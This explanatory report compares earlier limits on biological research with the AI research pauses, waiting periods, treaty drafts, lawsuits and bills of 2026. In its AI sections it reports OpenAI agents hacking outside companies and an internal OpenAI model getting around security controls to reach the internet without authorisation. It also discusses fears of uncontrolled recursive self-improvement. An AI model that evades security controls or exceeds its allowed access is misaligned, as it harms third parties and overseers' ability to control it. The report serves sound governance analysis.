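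Governments reacted quickly but unevenly. Vice's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, We're No Closer to Cloning Humans* reports that President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning within about a week, until a commission could study it. The commission advised against human cloning because it was too unsafe. Bills to prohibit it then stalled in Congress, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. An early UNESCO count, cited in the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*, found 21 countries with explicit prohibitions and eight that read existing laws as prohibiting it. The Lifeboat Foundation, a less reliable source, puts the number of countries with prohibitions at around 70 by 2018, along with 15 American states.

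The United Nations tried and failed to write a treaty on human cloning. Delegates agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but some governments also wanted to prohibit therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos to obtain stem cells for research or treatment, and others refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration (UN News, *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning*, 2005). It asks states to outlaw all types of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

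The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. In the United Nations record of the debate, Britain's representative blamed the failure on countries that would not let others permit therapeutic cloning, while Costa Rica's blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life. A treaty limited to the prohibition that everyone accepted might well have passed, but governments added a disputed one and lost the chance to make either binding.

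The law therefore had large gaps, and at least one group tried to use them. Clonaid, founded by a religious movement called the Raëlians, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it, then moved to the Bahamas. By 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 clones but had not let anyone test them. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) reports that few people believe the claims. A clone's nuclear DNA matches the donor's, so a genetic test could easily show whether a child was a clone if the family agreed to it.

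In the early years, laws against cloning babies held mostly because cloning was too difficult for anyone to do it. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts to clone primate embryos, and it did not succeed with human embryos until 2013.

The first cloned monkeys followed in 2018, when a Chinese team obtained two live births from six pregnancies and about 80 embryos. At that rate, a clinic would need about 40 embryos for each baby, and two of every three pregnancies would fail. The monkeys also came from fetal cells, which would be no use for copying an adult. So cloning a person may be possible, but it would still be dangerous and expensive, and it would require many women willing to take part.

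Demand for human cloning is harder to judge. Greely told Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that he saw no good reason to clone people. A clone would be a different person from the original, just as identical twins are different people. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed how to return ordinary mouse cells to an embryo-like state, and he and others soon did the same with human cells. This gave researchers a simpler way to get stem cells that match a patient, which removed the main scientific reason for cloning human embryos. But Greely admitted in 2020 that he found the apparent lack of interest from grieving parents, vain billionaires and scientists who want to be famous "a real mystery".

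Some interest in human cloning may survive. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* relays a 2026 MIT Technology Review investigation, which reported that the founders of the company R3 Bio had discussed growing brainless human clones as replacement bodies. The company denies any intention to create human clones. Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, listed illegality among the obstacles, along with safety and the lack of an artificial womb.

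Legal bans probably aren't the main reason human cloning hasn't happened, since no verified clone has appeared in the many countries without a ban. The bans may still have helped by making cloning look disreputable to doctors everywhere. He Jiankui, who was willing to break rules to be first, edited embryos rather than cloning them, which suggests that the reward for cloning was too small. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether bans in only some countries could stop something many people badly wanted to do.

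### What limits on stem-cell funding cost

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. His reason was a moral objection to destroying embryos, which is how scientists obtain the cells, rather than unknown harm. The policy still offers some of the best evidence of what a partial halt does to a field.

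Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, began with a set of important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them. They needed to know how many citations American scientists would have produced without the restriction. For comparison they used RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which scientists discovered at about the same time and which the policy did not affect. Their method, called difference-in-differences, amounts to

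effect = (change in US stem-cell research relative to other countries) − (the same change for RNA interference).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both fields, such as the growth of science outside the United States. It depends on the assumption that the two fields would otherwise have developed alike, which nobody can check directly.

American scientists published 35–40% fewer papers than expected. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities caught up almost completely, apparently by finding other sources of money. The shortfall was also smaller for papers written with foreign partners, since those partners often worked under looser rules. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, claimed that the limits had increased funding worldwide by prompting American states,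 companies and philanthropists to pay. Furman and colleagues' results are consistent with other funders stepping in, but they do not show that total funding rose.

The recovery limited the loss of research, though scientists at less prestigious universities were harmed more. If the aim had been to stop dangerous work, the recovery would have meant that the halt failed within about three years. A funding limit on a popular field may therefore work best when the government needs only a short delay.

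Restricting the use of a technology can do longer-lasting harm, because people improve it by using it. AI Impacts notes that nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaper and safer, and the high costs became another reason not to build.

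### Four ways to end a halt

| Ending | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Israel's law on human cloning | The halt ends | The evidence may not be ready |
| A stated finding | The 2024 call on mirror life | The halt continues | Nobody may be able to get the finding |
| A licensing regime | Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Each project waits for approval | Regulators may be too cautious |
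| Drift | International calls to halt ocean fertilisation | The halt fades or stays by default | Nobody weighs the evidence |

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to continue a halt. Israel passed a five-year cloning law in 1999, and its parliament had to vote to renew it. Supporters of a permanent ban often dislike expiry dates for this reason. The New Atlantis observes that proposals to revisit a cloning ban after a few years treat the objection to cloning as one about safety, which better techniques could answer.

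Tying the end of a halt to a stated finding makes the most sense when the only objection to the research is lack of knowledge. Pure examples are hard to find. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in, but nobody had said in advance which results would be enough, and the American pause of 2014 ended with a new review procedure instead of a finding. If scientists can't specify a convincing finding, a halt meant to last until one appears may become a ban.

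A licensing regime lets the regulator decide on projects one at a time instead of making a single decision about the whole field. The regulator can approve the safest projects first and require reports on the results, which help it judge later applications. This suits work where each project puts only a few people at risk, but it would be a poor way to end a halt on research with an organism whose first escape could be irreversible.

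Drift is common because it needs no agreement. Oceanographers stopped fertilising the sea for more than a decade, though nobody had decided the halt should last that long. Drift can also weaken a restriction that is still in force, if new techniques achieve what it was meant to prevent without breaking its terms, as has begun to happen with the oldest limit on embryo research.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

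After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, governments had to decide what scientists could do with embryos in the laboratory. An American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on growing them in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. Some of the British committee's members wanted no embryo research at all, while many scientists wanted as much freedom as possible. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and at least a dozen countries now have a similar rule in laws or guidelines.

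The committee could cite biological reasons for the limit. At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, and its nervous system has not yet begun to form. But development is gradual, and the committee could have defended a limit a few days earlier or later. Warnock wanted a number because an inspector can check it against a laboratory's records, even if people disagree about when an embryo acquires moral status. Under the British Act, scientists must stop when the streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first.

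The 14-day rule held for decades with hardly any known breaches, but for most of that time it restricted almost nothing researchers could actually do, because they could not keep embryos alive much beyond a week. The ban on cloned babies held for much the same reason, since cloning a human was difficult. The 14-day rule began to constrain research in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and destroyed them to stay within the limit.

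Scientists now have a stronger reason to culture human embryos past 14 days. Many organs start to form in the third and fourth weeks, and errors at that stage can cause miscarriages and birth defects. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute prohibition on culture past 14 days in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator, the HFEA, backed the same limit in late 2024. Supporters of 28 days point out that from roughly that stage onward, researchers can instead study tissue that women donate after abortions.

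Opponents reply that a limit does little to restrain research if it moves as soon as scientists can reach it. Warnock, who died in 2019, was wary of changing the rule because she valued a fixed limit as protection against a slippery slope. Supporters of a change can answer that Parliament set the limit when nobody could say what research beyond it would teach. Both arguments have some force, and a legislature could partly meet the opponents' objection by requiring a separate vote for each later extension.

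Researchers have learned to build embryo models from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel described models that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in the laboratory. A limit counted in days from fertilisation makes no sense for these models, because they are never fertilised, and British law on embryos does not clearly cover them. In 2024 scientists and ethicists issued a voluntary code for such models that relies on review by an oversight committee instead of a single time limit. The 14-day rule is still easy to check, but scientists can now use models to study part of the development that follows day 14 without breaking it.

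### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry their own small set of genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. Doctors can reduce the risk by removing the nucleus from a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria and replacing it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child then has DNA from three people, and a girl could pass the donor's mitochondria to her descendants.

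British law prohibited clinics from using such embryos to start a pregnancy. When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it kept the prohibition but let ministers propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to approval by both houses. Researchers therefore knew which use might become lawful and that Parliament would have to vote before any treatment.

An expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. In its first report, the panel listed experiments it wanted to see, including tests of one technique in monkeys. It later dropped the monkey test requirement because the technique worked poorly in monkeys for reasons that might not apply to people. This was sensible, but it also shows that a stated condition can change when scientists cannot meet it. In 2012, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined the ethics and the HFEA consulted the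 public.

By 2014 the panel had found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, which is weaker than finding them safe. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The regulations took effect that October, but the HFEA did not yet allow treatment. New laboratory work had shown that a few faulty mitochondria could travel with the transferred DNA and sometimes multiply. In its 2016 review the panel recommended cautious use, only for women for whom embryo testing was unlikely to work.

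The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and required separate approval for each patient. In 2023 it disclosed that there had been fewer than five births. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight children, including a pair of twins, born to seven of the 22 women who had begun treatment. Tests found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. In the other three, up to about 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth was faulty, well below the level that usually causes disease. All eight were developing normally, though a few had had health problems, which cleared up or were treated. The team plans to keep examining the children until they are five.

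These results came 17 years after the 2008 clause, and in that time some affected women will have become too old to have children. An American doctor, John Zhang, moved faster by carrying out the procedure in Mexico, where a boy was born in 2016. The boy's parents declined further tests of his mitochondria unless there was a medical need, so other families learned much less from his birth than from the births in Newcastle.

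## Restrictions on AI research proposed or adopted by late 2026

British clinics could not offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament had changed the law and a regulator had approved treatment for each patient, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to go ahead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, paused some of their own work. Legislators, campaigners and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that would bind other companies.

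Many of these measures target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. The fear is that people will lose control of systems that improve faster than anyone can study them. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this in full but may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

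Estimates of that danger are opinions, because there are no past cases to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Amodei has given odds of 1 in 4 for a different outcome, that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

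The table sorts the main measures by legal force. Frontier models are the most capable at any given time, and pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Legal force | Measure | What it restricts | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | US export controls, June 2026 | Access to Anthropic's newest models | Commerce Department | Lifted within weeks |
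| Voluntary | OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI | Additional safeguards |
| Voluntary | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | Enough progress on safety and security by January |
| Voluntary | Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | 14 days after training |
| Binding if a court agrees | Suit against five companies, November 2026 | Systems more capable than each company's current best | A California judge | A further court order |
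| Binding if enacted | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Congress, then a new department | Nothing for the ban; new safety rules for the pause |
| Binding if enacted | Amodei's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer |
| Binding on states that join | Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | A council led by the US and China | A safe way to build superintelligence |
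| None | Public statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |

### Appeals for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did so. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

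In the October 2025 statement, tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no time limit and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scientists set much the same conditions for gene-edited babies in 2015. In neither case has anyone explained how to tell when a consensus is broad enough.

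In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute recounts in Townhall. Like the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, they were asking for limits on their own field. But most of them would need their employers' agreement to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories and could stop on their own.

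In September, heads of state and government issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which supported an international governance institution. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed that support but wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. His FLI colleague Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, went further and asked every country to halt recursive self-improvement. Aguirre also reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that month that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

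### A treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty that would turn a prohibition on superintelligence into specific limits. They measure the scale of training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

- Training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
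- Anyone could do smaller training runs without permission.

Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a forbidden model on a small hidden cluster would be slow.

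Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Some existing models exceeded the limit of 10²⁴, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly four times as much.

They do not think limits on computing power would be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. After a little over six years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes 10²⁷, without breaking the limit. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms and chips. The restrictions would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

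This restriction on knowledge is harder to check than the limits on training, because a researcher can improve an algorithm on paper, without using chips that inspectors could count.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think the halt might last decades. They want it to cover every country because, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

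### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI later said the pause had set it back against competitors. A spokesperson said training would not resume until additional safeguards were in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. This condition for ending the pause is loose because OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough.

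In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its safety policy. In November it nevertheless announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He said the delay had freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models.

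Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic probably did move the date, since it had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But outsiders still cannot judge whether the extra weeks made the model safer.

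In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed, among other things, to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories, but they did not promise to stop any line of research. Thayer prefers the accord to years of rulemaking and thinks it avoids a complete halt that would help China. He proposes a second accord under which companies would use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users. This would limit research on AI self-improvement by leaving less computing power for it.

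### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei had proposed slowing AI development without halting it. He wanted evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns to legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits would be great, and because he believes that companies can build AI safely. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists his five principles:

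1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the danger is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
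5. An agency sets thresholds of capability, and blocks models that reach them without matching safety and security.

The fourth principle is the most direct restriction on research. Companies already use AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei does not want to forbid that. He wants to distinguish such work from a chain of models that build one another without human understanding. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agency could lengthen this period substantially. Research on alignment, safety and security would probably be exempt.

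Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its staff could not use the model to develop better ones until 30 April. In the meantime, they could study it and keep developing new models with the help of the previous one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the cycle without stopping it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. The exemption for safety work makes sense because the wait is more useful if people learn about the new model during it. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Some research is hard to classify because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

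Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each successive threshold.

### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best existing model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of one year.

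Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

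The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both come from the same model. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days, because it follows from what researchers can still do during each wait.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. Lifland expects many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.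 Someone who expects alignment to take one more year of research can reasonably agree with Amodei, but someone who expects it to take ten needs China's agreement.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver must stop, whereas Amodei offers to slow down slightly. If six more generations of Claude came before the danger point, as Häggström supposes, Anthropic's 14-day waits would total 84 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, another safety nonprofit, also thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

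Two other members of the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object to the fifth principle. Scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do, so Westover and Sheffield expect regulators who judge models one by one to approve dangerous ones. Approval could then make matters worse by reassuring people. The project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because a regulator can measure that without first estimating the danger. This is a strong argument for a cap while tests are poor, but someone still has to choose the level, and the treaty's drafters admit they do not know which level is safe.

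### Who would write and enforce the rules

Others fear that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked an earlier plan for approving models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. He expected models to wait for tests while China moved ahead.

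After the November essay, Sacks turned to the definition of a frontier model. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that he said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although today's frontier models take about 10²⁷. Under the lower threshold, a start-up that adapted a freely available 10²⁵ FLOP model might have to obey the full set of rules. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A higher threshold would make that clearer, but algorithms are improving and reducing the compute that capable models need, which is a reason not to set it too high.

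Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, criticises Anthropic's lobbying from the other side. He agrees with much of the essay, but says the only federal bill the company has supported would limit the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. If he and Sacks are describing the same draft, both could be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still require too little of each. Bullock suggests writing a bill that follows the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would test Amodei's sincerity better than guessing at his motives.

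Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is more worried about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without saying how to control the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does want a defined administrative process for deciding what to block, which partly answers this. But officials following that process would still lack evidence about danger, and Lifland, who wants the government to have the power to block, expects its judgements to be disputed whatever the procedure.

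Outside evaluators could check the companies' claims, but they need independence and access. Hot Air argues that Anthropic and its associates have too many ties to the people who would audit the companies. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that laboratories have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow.

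### Statutes in force

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage serious risks but does not forbid any line of research. Congress had not regulated AI as of November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

The federal government imposed one binding restriction that year, using a law written for another purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The order limited who could use the models, but Anthropic could continue its research.

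The lawsuits filed in 2026 are further evidence that American law does not directly prohibit AI research. Plaintiffs who wanted a judge to stop AI development relied on general laws about business and public safety, and they would presumably have cited a statute against the research itself if they had found one. The lawsuits provide little evidence about the law in other countries.

### Lawsuits and a bill in Congress

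On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on a Californian law against unfair competition, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. As Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, describes the complaint, it argues roughly as follows:

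1. The companies admit that their technology poses catastrophic risks, and they do not fully understand or control it.
2. Their systems have already broken into other people's computers.
3. By continuing, the companies violate California's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers.
4. A company cannot escape responsibility by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, because Californian law rules out that defence.

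The plaintiffs therefore want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm, which may help them show they have a right to sue.

Unlike the people who sued over the particle collider, these plaintiffs can cite harm that has happened. But it is hard to argue from those break-ins to the deaths of everyone on Earth. A judge convinced only by the break-ins might order better containment and let development continue. The order the plaintiffs seek would also be hard to apply, because a new model can be better at mathematics and worse at something else. It would preserve the leader's advantage over the other four companies, since each could keep its own best system.

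The plaintiffs in two other sets of cases are asking for less. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to users, but they also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so the order could last indefinitely.

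The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules and a way to review models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

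The scope of the ban would depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Existing models arguably do that. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by requiring a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Under either wording, a system that could destroy or disempower humanity would also count, but regulators would have to establish that it had this ability without letting it attempt either act.

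Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which may improve the prospects for regulation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

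## Where the precedents transfer to AI research and where they do not

People drafting AI bills can borrow from fifty years of restrictions on other research. Several groups have already argued from precedent, mostly from nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA.

Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties throughout their draft. Their model for monitoring chip factories is a 1987 missile treaty that allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. They write that a precedent shows governments can agree to a measure, but not that the measure would work for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a treaty against superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

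*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even if the two fields differ. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze the current ranking of countries might fail for the same reason.

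*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) examines the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary principles from a 2017 meeting that the Future of Life Institute held at the same conference centre. It objects that this format lets the people who build a technology set the terms of public debate about it. The biologists stopped their experiments before meeting to discuss them, whereas the institute called for a pause in 2023, six years after its meeting and a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Participants at a reunion at Asilomar in 2000 had already concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because scientists had acquired commercial interests. The objection about commercial interests applies even more strongly to AI companies.

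### Where to draw the line

Placing an edited embryo in a womb is a single act on a known date. Legislators can forbid that act and still allow laboratory research, because an embryo in a dish cannot become a child. An AI training run, by contrast, is an experiment that also makes a product. When the run ends, the company has a model that it can study, sell, copy or put to work on its own research.

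The mirror bacterium is a closer match to AI, since it is hazardous as soon as someone makes it. Scher and colleagues likewise want to stop developers before they train a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also have to control its use.

The best argument for applying the embryo rules to AI is that the amount of training, like an embryo's age, can be measured. An inspector can count the operations used in training without deciding what intelligence is. But the count is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep improving a model after its main training run, so the draft treaty needs a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for that stage. They can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computing power per question.

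Recursive self-improvement is even harder to define. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

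Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but opposes treating every use of AI to improve AI as suspect. The distinction makes sense at the extremes, but most of the work now falls between them. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Nobody has shown at what percentage people would no longer have practical oversight.

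### Visibility

Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than most of the work that earlier restrictions covered. Satellites could not have detected He Jiankui's work on embryos, for example. Scher and colleagues think the largest AI data centres, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The supply of chips is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the most advanced machines for printing them.

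Ideas leave no such traces. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. They hope the interviews they propose would still uncover forbidden work, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews seem more likely to expose a large team than two people with a whiteboard. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, because Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security.

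The advantage of visible data centres may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that outsiders can see what AI projects are doing largely because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

### Few developers, large rewards

Few organisations can train a frontier model, which should make a halt easier to maintain, as it does for mirror life. But hardly anyone wants to pay for a mirror bacterium, whereas the leading AI developers expect enormous revenues and governments expect military advantages. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

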